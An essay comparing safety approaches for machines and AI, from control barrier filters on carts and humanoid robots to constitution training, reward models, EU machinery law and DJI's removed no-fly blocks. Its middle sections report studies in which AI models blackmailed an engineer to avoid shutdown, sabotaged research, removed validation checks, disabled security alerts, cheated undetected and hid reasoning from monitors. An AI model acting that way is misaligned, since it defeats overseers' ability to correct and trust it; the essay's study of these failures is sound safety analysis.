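
where dh/dt is how fast h changes under the command and α is a positive number that the designer chooses. Far from the boundary h is large, so the machine may approach the boundary quickly. At the boundary h is zero, so it may not fall any further, and the machine cannot cross. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, developed this form because older rules did not let h fall at all, which needlessly restricted machines that were well within their limits. Among the allowed commands, the filter picks the one closest to what the main controller requested.

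Take a cart that is d metres from a wall and moving towards it at speed v, with brakes that can slow it at a rate b. It needs v²/2b metres to stop, so a suitable function is

h = d − v²/2b

At 2 metres a second, with brakes that manage 4 m/s², the cart needs 0.5 metres. If u is the cart's acceleration, with braking as a negative number, the rule becomes

u ≤ −b + α·b·h/v

If α is 4 per second and the cart is moving at 2 metres a second, it may still speed up when it is 1.25 metres from the wall. At 1 metre it may hold its speed. At 0.75 metres it must brake at half strength, and at 0.5 metres at full strength.

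Ames and colleagues simulated a car that was set to drive at 22 metres a second and came up behind a slower one. Their first filter kept a gap of 1.8 seconds between the cars, but it ignored the limits on braking and braked harder than the usual comfort limits allow. They then built the braking limit into h, so that the car could always keep the gap with the force available.

Suppose that damage halves the cart's braking to 2 m/s², so that it needs a full metre to stop, but the filter still uses the old figure. The filter lets the cart hold 2 metres a second until it is a metre from the wall. The damaged cart could only just stop from there by braking as hard as it can, but the filter applies the brakes gradually, and the cart hits the wall at about 0.8 metres a second. A Simplex monitor with the same old figure would not brake until the last half metre, and the cart would hit the wall at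 about 1.4 metres a second. In both cases the software works as designed and still enforces the constraint, but, as with the heavier tool on the factory arm, the constraint no longer matches the machine.

With α at 2 per second, the filter would start braking 1.5 metres from the wall, and even the damaged cart would stop in time. The designer might have chosen that setting only for a smoother ride. It would also slow the cart every day, while the damage it protects against might never happen.

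### A humanoid robot with and without a filter

In *Constrained Whole-Body Tracking for Humanoid Robots*, Morton, Mohnot and Pavone (2026) tested such filters on fast whole-body movement, a task that suits learned controllers. They used the Unitree G1, a two-legged robot, with two existing controllers, TWIST2 and SONIC. Both controllers were trained by reinforcement learning to copy recorded human motion. They take a person's movement as a reference and output commands for the robot's joints.

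One task had the robot cross its arms without letting them collide. Designers know the shape of a robot's body during training and often include self-collision in the training score. The other task was a karate chop that had to stop above a table, a limit that nobody could have specified in training. The researchers ran 100 simulated trials for each method and task, varying details such as the table's height and the speed of the motion, which ranged from half to double. They compared no filter, a filter on the reference motion, a filter on the joint commands, and both filters together.

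| Arrangement | Arms collide, % of frames (TWIST2 / SONIC) | Hand past the table surface, % of frames (TWIST2 / SONIC) |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 37.6 / 37.7 | 20.6 / 18.9 |
| Filter on reference motion | 8.5 / 7.5 | 12.6 / 7.6 |
| Filter on joint commands | 0.35 / 1.24 | 0.28 / 3.10 |
| Both filters | 0.02 / 0.00 | 0.05 / 0.29 |

Without a filter, the deepest overshoot in the karate chop averaged 42 centimetres for TWIST2 and 25 centimetres for SONIC. With both filters, it was a quarter of a millimetre or less. Filtering the reference motion alone was not enough because the controller did not follow the reference exactly, so the arm could overshoot a safe reference and collide. Morton and colleagues conclude that learned controllers of this kind are not guaranteed to keep even the limits known in training, and that an explicit filter helps with those limits too.

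Morton and colleagues repeated the karate chop on a real G1 with TWIST2. The filter on the joint commands, which had done well in simulation, let the hand go slightly too far in fast movements. They point to delays, sensor noise and small errors in the filter's model of the robot, such as unmodelled friction. With both filters, the hand stayed within the limit here too.

This is good evidence that a separate filter works when its information is accurate. The researchers supplied the position of the table and assumed a flat floor, and they did not test pushes strong enough to knock the robot over. They also relaxed the limits, as most engineers do in practice. If two limits conflict, their filter breaks one slightly, with a large penalty in the calculation, because otherwise it would have no command to send. The proof that a machine never leaves its safe states does not cover this case.

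A filter that looks only one step ahead can also fail to keep a robot safe. When the robot had to walk under a bar at head height, it could avoid the bar by bending forwards or backwards, but bending backwards made it unstable. When an object approached the robot as it stood still, the filter treated the robot's feet as fixed, so it could not find a way to avoid the collision. The robot needed to take a step, which required a separate planner.

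### The device's assumptions

The main criticism of this view is that the safety device, though separate from the controller, shares the same body and surroundings. It relies on assumed figures for braking, weight and friction, and on an assumed map of the obstacles. Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee derived from a model becomes invalid when the real machine differs significantly from the model. In one of Morton and colleagues' tests, the filter's model allowed the robot's feet to leave the floor when in fact they had to stay on it. The robot leaned past its limit even though the filter was active throughout. The F-16's system relies on digital terrain data, so it would not protect against a hill missing from that data.

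Designers can allow for some error by assuming the worst case. If the cart's filter assumes brakes of 2 m/s², the cart can still stop in time after damage halves its original braking, but it must drive more slowly near walls even when undamaged. Small errors can also have small effects. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which a disturbed machine stays within a somewhat larger set of states than the intended one. That may be acceptable for a hand near a table if the designer has left a few millimetres to spare, but halved brakes are a much larger error.

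The usual reply to the criticism is that the device can re-estimate its figures while the machine runs. This is easiest for monitors that simulate the backup manoeuvre, because only the numbers in the simulation have to change. If the designer worked out the safe states in advance, someone has to work them out again. For humanoids, re-estimation is still mostly a plan. Morton and colleagues intend to connect their filter to estimates from the robot's own sensors.

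Re-estimation helps only if it comes early enough. Suppose the cart's filter detects the weak brakes 0.6 metres from the wall, at 2 metres a second. The corrected formula requires braking at 3.6 m/s², but the brakes can manage only 2, so no permitted command exists. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives ways to calculate beforehand, for machines that obey linear equations, the region in which a safe command will always be available. But the calculation takes the actuator limits as given, so it has to start from the true strength of the brakes.

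The cart therefore has to test its brakes before it needs them, perhaps with a hard stop in an open area each morning. Category 2 designs test their circuits for the same reason. Such tests can be hard to interpret because, as Gao and colleagues observe, several conditions may change at once. A wet floor and worn brake pads can give the same reading, but the floor may be dry in the next room, while the pads will still be worn.

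Re-estimation also creates a new way to lose the constraint, because a faulty sensor that exaggerates the braking would let the cart drive closer to the wall. As a precaution, the device could tighten its limits by itself but require a person to loosen them. Current standards offer little guidance on this. DGUV notes that the rules in ISO 13849-1 for changing safety settings through software cover only manual changes by authorised people. According to KAN, the final drafts of the robot standard did not support the use of self-developing AI in safety functions. Each addition also makes the device harder to check, and the main reason for using a separate device was that it would be easy to check.

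Someone also has to write the constraint as a formula. This is straightforward for a distance, a speed or a joint angle, but much harder for a rule such as "do not hand a child anything dangerous". Whether an object is dangerous depends on what it is, how old the child is and what the child is likely to do with it. Morton and colleagues say that their filter does not do this kind of reasoning about meaning.

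## Third view: the machine should be trained to understand the constraint

People who hold the third view would train a machine on the reasons for a rule as well as the rule itself, and expect it to handle cases that nobody listed. A household robot whose only rule is not to hand children knives may still hand them hot coffee. A robot that has learned why knives are dangerous to children might withhold the coffee too.

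The same reasoning applies to the factory arm with the heavier tool. A controller that had learned what the scanner's zone was for could detect the arm's longer stopping time and reduce its speed.

AI developers have taken this idea furthest. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trains them on a constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should act and why. OpenAI has a similar document, the Model Spec, and OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tests of whether models follow it. Google DeepMind writes constitutions for robots and tests whether the models that control them recognise danger. In this debate, a model understands a constraint to the extent that it can be observed following it in situations unlike those it was trained on, which researchers call generalising.

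### How developers train a constraint into a model

Developers start with a model that has learned to predict the next word across a very large body of text. This gives it skills, as well as expectations about how people and machines behave. Developers then train it further in up to four ways.

The first method continues training the model on text. A language model writes articles, essays and stories that state the principles or show them at work, and the model in training learns to predict these documents word by word. The second method uses examples that each pair a request with a good answer. If the model would give that answer with probability p, its error is −log p, which falls to zero as p approaches 1. Training reduces this error and so makes the good answer more likely.

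The third kind relies on comparisons, because people often find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a perfect one. Developers use these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, which gives every answer a score r. The scores predict which answer people will prefer:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(r<sub>A</sub> − r<sub>B</sub>)</sup>)

Suppose putting the coffee out of the child's reach scores 1.5 and handing it over scores −0.5. The formula predicts that people will prefer putting it out of reach 88 per cent of the time. If they prefer it more often, training moves the two scores further apart. In a variant called constitutional AI, a language model makes the comparisons using written principles, so a short document can replace many thousands of human choices.

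Reinforcement learning then uses the scores. The model produces its own answers, and each answer shifts the weights by roughly this rule:

w becomes w + η (r − r̄) ∂log p/∂w

Here r̄ is the average score, p is the probability of the answer the model gave, and η is the step size. Answers that score above average become more likely and the rest become less likely. This method can correct mistakes that the model tends to make but nobody would think to write into an example.

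Since all four kinds of training work by changing weights, later fine-tuning, pruning or quantisation can weaken the result, and so can deliberate tampering.

### Refusals with and without reasons

The most detailed evidence for the third view comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). Earlier tests at Anthropic had put AI models from several companies into fictional dilemmas, with a goal and tools to act with. Some models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

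Kutasov and colleagues trace Claude's failures mainly to a gap in its safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of conversations. They think that when Claude was given the unfamiliar job of reading email and taking actions, it fell back on what it had absorbed from stories about AI. In one test, Claude also misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a different name, so the constraint was partly tied to a character as well as a setting.

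The researchers then tried to repair Claude Sonnet 4 with different sets of examples. They measured how often it misbehaved in three kinds of scenario: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Set sizes are in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Extra training | Size | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Refusals in scenarios much like the test | 30 million tokens | 15% |
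| Refusals in similar scenarios, with ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% or less |

In the second and third rows, the model always refuses to do wrong. To get the better answers, the researchers gave the model extra instructions while it wrote them, such as to think carefully and be open about its uncertainty, and deleted those instructions before training. These answers discussed why the act was wrong, while the plain refusals often ignored the opportunity to do wrong. The researchers repeated some of the measurements with sets of equal size and got similar results, so the number of examples does not explain the difference.

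The advice set is the stronger evidence for generalisation because it hardly resembles the test. In the advice conversations a person faces the dilemma, and the model has no tools and nothing of its own at stake. Claude wrote an answer to each request and then revised it to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without the revision, the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent, hardly better than with no training, so careless examples of good conduct were of little use even when they covered the right subject.

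Training on texts about the constitution, together with stories of AIs behaving well, also cut the blackmail rate, from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories did not target blackmail. The models that recalled the constitution best tended to do better on the blackmail test, which suggests that they had not just learned to recite it. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

### How far the training carries

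In the same experiments, training on scenarios close to the test improved the test score but did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate automated audit. A developer relying on the test would have thought the model behaved better than it did. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such scenarios, and the model's blackmail rate fell nearly to zero. But in situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model with the newer training.

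Seven months after Kutasov and colleagues published, Lindsey (2026), whose team at the same company studies what happens inside AI models, gave a less hopeful assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update*. He writes that alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developers intend, often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also mentions incidents outside the laboratory in which Claude and other AI models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

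The two accounts are compatible because Lindsey describes the usual result of training and Kutasov and colleagues describe the best results. Kutasov and colleagues tried many kinds of training and reported that the obvious ones carried over badly, while a few carried over well. Their best results come mostly from three kinds of fictional scenario, in tests run by the company that built the model, and they say that a score of zero is no guarantee. As with weapon parts, a long run of tests can miss rare failures, and these tests cover only the situations the testers thought of.

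OpenAI's audits have found models removing validation checks that blocked their progress, much as the factory worker bridged the gate switch. In another case, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include security alerts and disabled them. It was following the instruction but had misjudged its purpose. An ordinary program could not have made that mistake, because it would not have interpreted the instruction.

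### A goal with its sign reversed

A constraint that works as a goal can also go wrong in a way that a fence cannot. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes a case that Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI came across by accident. They were training a language model to continue passages in a cheerful tone. Raters compared possible continuations, a reward model learned from their choices, and reinforcement learning trained the language model to get higher scores from it. The raters had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text.

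A reorganisation of the code introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. In the rule above, r became −r, so training made the worst answers more likely. A flipped reward would usually produce gibberish, but the bug also affected a second term, meant to keep the model's writing close to ordinary language, and the text remained fluent. The model soon wrote only sexually explicit material. The researchers were asleep and did not find out until the run had finished.

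If the reward had dropped out, the model would have carried on writing as before. Instead, the reward was reversed, so training used people's careful ratings to steer the model toward the text they had rated worst. A reward model that recognises harm more accurately gives a reversed training run a more accurate target. The constraint also failed before the model's skill did, which is the worst order, because the model then used that skill to pursue what the constraint was there to prevent.

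A sign error can occur in a separate safety device too. If a programmer reversed the sign of h in the cart's filter, the filter would treat the forbidden positions as the safe ones. But the filter is a few lines long, and the first trial run would show the mistake. A reward model has too many weights for anyone to read, so developers have to find its errors in the behaviour of the model it trains. Because the error occurs in training, they have time to find it and discard the trained model before anyone uses it.

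### Watching the training

Ziegler and colleagues suggested copying the cord that lets any worker in Toyota's factories stop the production line, so that anyone rating the text could have stopped the training. Developers now have more elaborate versions. OpenAI tracks signs of misbehaviour from step to step during reinforcement learning and uses them to decide whether to continue, change or pause a run. Anthropic began assessing a model's alignment during training with the Claude 4 family.

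OpenAI also runs fixed sets of tests on each new model and compares the results with those of earlier models. It gives auditing agents a large amount of computing power to search for ways to make a model misbehave. An agent can change the task or setting, observe the response and try again, which may expose failures too rare to appear in ordinary use.

These checks would very probably catch another complete reversal, because the model's behaviour would change so much. Smaller errors in the score are harder to find. When Kutasov and colleagues selected training examples with Anthropic's own reward model of the time, the results were worse than with a simple check for refusals. The reward model's sign was correct, but they believe it was poor at recognising good behaviour when an AI acts on its own, so it still rewarded some of the wrong things.

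Paul Christiano, who worked on the 2019 experiment and helped invent this way of training, doubts that the available remedies are reliable yet. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he argues that current methods produce models that pursue high scores, and that penalising cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. A penalty lowers the score only for cheating that the scorer detects, so a model can still raise its score by cheating undetected. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit a badly designed score.

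OpenAI acknowledges that its monitors may miss misbehaviour, and that models are getting better at telling a test from real use. In one study the tests were still useful, because models that scored better in them also tended to behave better in real use, though the two rates differed. Lindsey says newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which leaves less for a human or a monitoring program to read. His team is therefore working on ways to inspect a model's internal activity directly.

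### When the model controls a body

Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues argue in *Beyond alignment* (*Science Robotics*, 2026) that the safety training developed for chatbots is not enough for a robot that runs on the same kind of model. A chatbot can learn to refuse certain requests, such as one for bomb-making instructions, whoever is asking, but a robot often gets requests that are harmless in themselves and become dangerous only in some situations. As one of the researchers says in Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), pouring hot water into a mug is fine, but pouring it onto someone's hand is not.

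Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* points out that the tilt, the flow and the path of the kettle are the same in both cases. A filter that checks only the movement will therefore pass both, and so will a model that checks only the wording of the request. The robot has to connect the request with what its cameras show at that moment, and it has to do this before it pours, because boiling water can't be taken back.

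*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, a position paper, divides robot safety into three kinds. Action safety concerns what the robot can physically do within its limits, decision safety concerns whether an action suits the situation, and human-centred safety concerns whether the robot conforms to people's intentions and expectations. Most standards for factory robots deal with action safety. Chatbot training bears on the other two, but it teaches them through text.

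### Testing whether robots recognise danger

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark measures how safe a model's decisions are. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) defines the score as the proportion of "safe" or "unsafe" answers that match human judgements. Some of the benchmark's questions are based on reports of real injuries. Google DeepMind also used similar questions to train Gemini Robotics-ER, a model that reasons about physical scenes for robots.

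*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) also describes using the benchmark to improve written rules for robots. Answers given under one automatically generated constitution agreed with people's 68.7 per cent of the time. After a program amended the rules, agreement rose to 80.6 per cent. The gain came from better wording, which supports the idea that models can apply principles. But answers under the amended rules still differed from people's on about one question in five.

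The second version, by Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, has harder questions. In one part, the model must judge how severe an injury is likely to be. In another, it watches a video and must identify the last moment at which someone could have prevented the accident. A third part gives the model the limits of a particular body, for example that each arm can carry at most 10 kilograms and both together at most 20, and the model must point to the objects in a picture that it may lift. This tests whether the model can apply a stated limit to what it sees. A model could pass and still overload a damaged arm, because it is given the 10-kilogram limit and doesn't have to work out what the arm can carry.

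Newer models do better on safety. According to *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6*, a post by the AI data company Labellerr, that model outperformed the general-purpose Gemini 3.0 Flash by 6 per cent on injury scenarios in text and by 10 per cent on those in video. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that its successor, ER 2, released in July 2026, is significantly better at following safety instructions and monitoring the safety of people nearby. Digital Trends' *Google's new AI gives robots better balance, smarter hands, and teamwork capabilities* describes a new test, ASIMOV-Agentic, which checks whether a robot's model refuses a risky action or asks a human for help. This is a more relevant test, since a model can label a picture correctly and still choose the wrong action. In November, Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) presented the next model in the line as an improvement in both safety and dexterity.

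These scores are hard to compare with the failure rates in industrial standards, partly because a benchmark consists largely of risky situations, unlike a robot's working day. As a rough comparison, a household robot that made one safety judgement an hour and got 99.9 per cent of them right would make a mistake about every six weeks of continuous operation, though most of the mistakes might do no harm. The safety stop on a factory robot, at performance level *d*, must average less than one dangerous failure per million hours.

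Few of the people who train robots in this way would rely on training alone. Robey and colleagues recommend written rules for the model, safety data in its training, and checks at several stages between the instruction and the movement. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a system in which the model reasons about safety before acting and calls on simpler subsystems, such as one for avoiding collisions. That subsystem can keep the robot's arm from striking a child, but it will not stop the arm from handing over the coffee if the model wrongly decides that the child may have it.

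## Fourth view: people, access and law should carry the safety

Somebody had to choose, install and maintain each constraint described so far. People who hold the fourth view conclude that safety is a property of the whole arrangement of people, rules and machines. They think a constraint inside the machine can help, but safety should not rest on it. If a household robot hands a child hot coffee, they want to know who sold the robot for use around children and whether anyone had tested it in a kitchen first.

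### Laws for the people who deploy robots

In 2009 the roboticist Robin Murphy and David Woods, who studies how people work with automation, proposed three "laws of responsible robotics" to replace the ones in Isaac Asimov's stories. Asimov's laws bind the robot, but the first new law forbids people to deploy a robot unless it and the people working with it together meet the highest legal and professional standards. The second is "A robot must respond to humans as appropriate for their roles", so a robot might ignore a hacker, or ask someone who exceeds their authority to have a superior confirm the order. The third lets a robot protect itself as long as control can pass smoothly between it and people.

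Murphy and Woods object that Asimov's laws make the robot responsible for safety. Legally a robot is a product, so its owner or maker is liable for what it does. After an accident, people look for whoever set the robot up wrongly or failed to stop it. In 2009, Murphy and Woods also doubted that robots could reliably recognise people or follow open-ended speech. Machines have since become far better at both, but the liability argument does not depend on the robot's abilities.

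Murphy and Woods ask engineers only for a written safety plan, checklists, a recorder like an aircraft's black box, and sensible default behaviour, such as stopping when the GPS signal drops out. Robot makers of the time did not yet include such behaviour as standard. They also criticised researchers who found permits tedious and preferred asking for forgiveness to asking for permission. In 1995 the authorities in Kansas stopped a Carnegie Mellon University team that was crossing the United States in a self-steering car without all the permits it needed.

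### Accidents as failures of control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, supplied much of the theory behind this view. In her model, STAMP, an accident happens when a system fails to enforce the limits that keep it safe, whereas investigators often explain accidents as chains of broken parts and mistakes. Enforcing those limits takes control at many levels. A factory arm's controller runs the motors, a technician oversees the controller, a manager supervises the technician, and a regulator oversees the company. Each level instructs the one below, needs feedback from it, and relies on a picture of what is happening there, which Leveson calls a process model. Accidents become likely when that picture is wrong.

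After the worker bridges the gate switch, the controller wrongly registers the gate as closed, and the manager sees output rise without knowing about the wire. A chain-of-events analysis could end with the worker. An investigator using Leveson's approach would also ask why castings jam so often, who set a target that left no time for restarts, and why nobody noticed that the gate had apparently stayed shut for a month. If the company removes the wire without addressing these problems, someone will probably bridge the switch again.

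The heavier tool fits this model even better. No part broke, and the people who fitted the tool may have followed all their instructions, but the engineer who had calculated the scanner's zone never heard about the change.

Leveson and Clark Turner had investigated a real case of this kind. Software errors caused overdoses from the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine, but the manufacturer's handling of reports let them continue. When a clinic in Texas reported a suspected overdose in 1986, the manufacturer's staff replied that the machine could not overdose a patient and that they knew of no other cases, although hospitals had already reported some. About three weeks later, the same machine gave another patient at the clinic a fatal dose.

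STAMP is better at explaining accidents than at predicting how often they will happen. It gives no figure to compare with one dangerous failure in a million hours, and an investigator who looks hard enough can find missing feedback in almost any organisation. But the failure rates in the standards cover faults in the safety circuit, and neither the wire nor the heavier tool was such a fault.

### What a model cannot know

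Engineers who assess a self-driving car look at the roads, speed limits and weather it will encounter. Work on the most advanced AI models usually looks at general tendencies, such as whether a model will explain how to make a bomb. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call the first approach "downstream" and the second "upstream".

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that most questions about misuse cannot be answered by looking at the model alone. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks the reader into opening a harmful link. The email might only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click. The harm is in the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to. A model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all, which would also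 block ordinary marketing emails.

The same problem arises with disinformation. Even if a model refuses every request to write something false, a propagandist can ask it for accurate summaries of real news stories and add misleading context afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research which found that true but misleading posts contributed 50 times as much to vaccine hesitancy as false ones.

They would therefore put most defences where the harm happens. Email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses catch phishing whether a person or a model wrote it. They would also have outside testers, rather than developers, find out what attackers can do with a new model. A developer that finds its model useful to hackers, and can't prevent it, must either withhold the model or admit to releasing it anyway, so it has a reason not to look too closely.

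The essay allows for exceptions. Child sexual abuse imagery is harmful however it is used, so a model should refuse to produce it. Many developers also block all nude images, because a model cannot tell whether the person shown has consented. This burdens some legitimate users, but much less than a ban on emails would. Whether a blanket refusal is justified therefore depends on how much legitimate use it would prevent, which varies by type of request.

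*AI safety is sometimes a model property* replies that some protections work best in the model and others in the system around it or the place of use, and that choosing between them takes skill, so a general rule against either is unhelpful. This seems right, and the original essay's own exceptions support it. The essay's example of biological weapons has also become less reassuring since 2024, when it could argue that the hard steps were practical ones, such as obtaining materials and growing cells, and that a model's help with facts added little. That argument weakens as models get better at helping with practical steps.

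### A bomb robot in Dallas

On 7 July 2016 a gunman killed five police officers in Dallas and then held out in a college building. After hours of negotiation, the police fixed about a pound of plastic explosive to the arm of a remote-controlled bomb-disposal robot, drove it close to him and set off the charge, killing him. It was probably the first time American police had deliberately killed someone with a robot.

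The police did not break any constraint in the machine. The robot's designers meant it to carry explosives, and a person steered it throughout. A safety filter that checked the arm's speed and load would have allowed every movement, and one that blocked the robot from carrying explosives would have made it useless for its ordinary job. As with the phishing email, whether the use was proper depended on the reason for carrying the charge, which lay outside the machine.

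The city had no rule made in advance for this use of a robot, so only the ordinary rules on when police may kill applied. The police chief, David Brown, defended the decision as the only way to avoid exposing more officers to danger, and a grand jury later declined to charge anyone. San Francisco tried to write a rule in 2022, when its board voted to let police use robots to kill in extreme cases, but the board reversed itself a week later after protests. A rule can separate extreme cases from others, which the robot cannot do, but the rule can also change within a week while the robots stay the same.

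### DJI removes its flight blocks

The Chinese company DJI, the largest maker of consumer drones, introduced a built-in constraint in 2013. Over the following years, the system stopped its drones from entering restricted areas around places such as airports and prisons. From 13 January 2025, DJI removed the block for American pilots who updated their app, and they got only a warning they could dismiss when they approached one of these areas.

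The manufacturer removed this constraint itself, without any damage, repurposing or tampering, and the drones fly as well as before. When a constraint depends on a company's software, the company can remove it whenever it chooses.

DJI (2025) explained that drones were new and there were few rules when it started the system. Since then, it said, aviation authorities have published official maps and begun to enforce them, and the operator bears the final responsibility under those rules. Drones in the United States must also use Remote ID, which broadcasts their identity and location. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* reports that Adam Welsh, the company's policy chief, said this gives authorities the means to enforce the existing rules.

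The argument about maps is fair. DJI had drawn its own zones, and a pilot with official permission to fly in one might still have needed the company to unlock the drone. The new version shows the zones of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which grants that permission. The argument about Remote ID is weaker, because Remote ID helps the police find a pilot but does not keep the drone away from an aircraft. DJI had also built the blocks to prevent unintentional flights into restricted areas, and a pilot who doesn't know the rules is the one most likely to tap past a warning.

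Brendan Schulman, who used to run policy at DJI, made a similar criticism. The Day After AI's *DJI Ends Geofencing* reports that he saw "substantial evidence" that the blocks had made aviation safer, and that he mentioned a DJI drone that crashed on the White House lawn in 2015. Welsh answered that there was "no evidence of increased risk" in Europe, where DJI had made the change a year earlier.

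This is weak support for the change. DJI made it in Britain and a few EU countries, including France and Germany, in January 2024, and in three more that June, so the record was a year long at most. Blocks also stayed in place around British airports, where a stray drone would do the most harm. Serious collisions are also rare. If they happen once in five years on average, the chance of a year without one is 82 per cent. If the change doubled the risk, the chance would still be 67 per cent, so a year without a collision is little evidence that the risk didn't double.

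The evidence against DJI is no better. The Droning Company's *DJI Removes No-Fly Zones* (2025), a trade article, mentioned a DJI drone that had just hit a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles. But that collision happened on 9 January, before the change took effect, so if anything it shows that the old system did not keep every drone out. The damaged aircraft went out of service in the middle of the fires, and the drone's pilot later pleaded guilty to a federal offence.

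### Altered machines under European law

The EU's machinery regulation, which replaces a directive from 2006, deals directly with both tampering and refits. A maker must protect the software and data that a machine's safety depends on against "accidental or intentional corruption", so the duty covers damage as well as tampering. The machine must record any change to its software or settings, such as an edited speed limit, whether legitimate or not. It must also be able to show at any time which safety software it is running. The log of safety software versions must cover five years after each upload.

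A wire across a gate switch would not show up in a software log, but other provisions apply. Protective devices must not be easy to bypass, and bridging a switch is surely "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which designers have to plan for. The regulation also lets a maker provide a legitimate mode for working with a guard open. A selector that locks in position must then turn off all other modes, the machine may move only while someone holds down a control, and the movement must carry less risk than usual. A worker who has to clear a jam can then do it without defeating the switch, which makes the wire less tempting.

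The regulation's rule on refits applies to a *substantial modification*, a physical or digital change that the maker did not plan for and that creates a new hazard or increases a risk. The change must also require either a new guard or protective device that involves changing the safety controls, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong. Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties for the machine or the part affected, including assessing its risks and declaring, on their sole responsibility, that it complies with the law.

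Suppose a factory fits the arm with a tool heavier than anything the robot's maker planned for, and the arm can now reach a person before it stops. If the factory has to add a gate whose interlock must be connected to the safety controls, it legally becomes the arm's manufacturer. If it only has to move the edge of the scanner's zone out by half a metre, the definition may not apply, because nobody has added a device. The definition also doesn't apply to a tool the maker did plan for, even though the zone may be just as wrong for it. The wire across the gate switch probably falls outside the definition too, because the remedy is to remove it. The new rule therefore won't cover some important refits, though employers still have separate duties to their workers in all these cases.

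Private owners who alter their own machines for their own use are exempt. The regulation also excludes weapons, cars, aircraft, and machines specially designed for the police or the military, so it would not cover a police bomb robot.

As of December 2026 the regulation is still due to apply from 20 January 2027. The original text gave 14 January, a miscalculation the EU corrected within a week. In January 2026 *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026), published by CECIMO, the European machine tool makers' association, asked for manufacturers to have more time on the corruption rule. It argued that the technical standards would not be ready until late in the year, and asked for the rule to follow the timetable of the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products whose main duties start in December 2027. IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the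 new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* lists every change up to late July 2026, and none of them grants the delay. Each member state sets its own penalties, which may be criminal for serious breaches.

One of those changes affects machines whose safety devices use AI. The EU's AI Act would have applied its own strict requirements to many of them, but a law in force since 27 July 2026 takes machinery out of that regime and gives the European Commission until 2 August 2028 to write equivalent requirements into the machinery regulation. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* calls the interval a "two-year limbo". Its hypothetical example is a forklift whose AI brake fails to recognise a person and leaves no record to show the driver why.

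The gap is narrower than that example suggests. The machinery regulation already requires machines with self-changing behaviour to record data on safety decisions and keep it for a year, and an outside body must check safety devices that keep learning. But the records are meant to prove compliance to an authority that asks for them, so the forklift driver has no right to them under that rule. Britain's Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade expects few machines to meet the definition of high-risk AI for now (*Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation*, 2026).

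### Autonomous weapons

The main US rules for autonomous weapons come from a Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09. The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), replaced a 2012 version. It requires hardware and software to have anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity in proportion to what could happen if the weapon attacked the wrong target or an unauthorised person interfered with it. The Federation of American Scientists noted at the time that the 2012 version listed enemy cyberattack, human error and faulty code among the possible causes of failure.

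Most of the directive is about people. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force, and senior officials must approve some kinds of weapon before development and again before use. These approvals are meant to keep the department from fielding a bad weapon, whereas an anti-tamper seal protects against an enemy who captures one.

The department can rewrite these rules itself, and in 2026 the president told it to. A memorandum of 5 June ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary to ask what would protect troops and allies if the revision shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement (Gallego, 2026). In late July Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions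 Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending.

### Before and after the harm

Critics of the fourth view object that law mostly acts after the harm. A court can fine the drone pilot only after the aircraft has missed its flights. The threat of a fine deters people in advance only when the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it is greater than the gain. If a factory makes an extra €20,000 a year by running with a bridged switch, and inspectors catch one such factory in 20 each year, the fine has to exceed €400,000.

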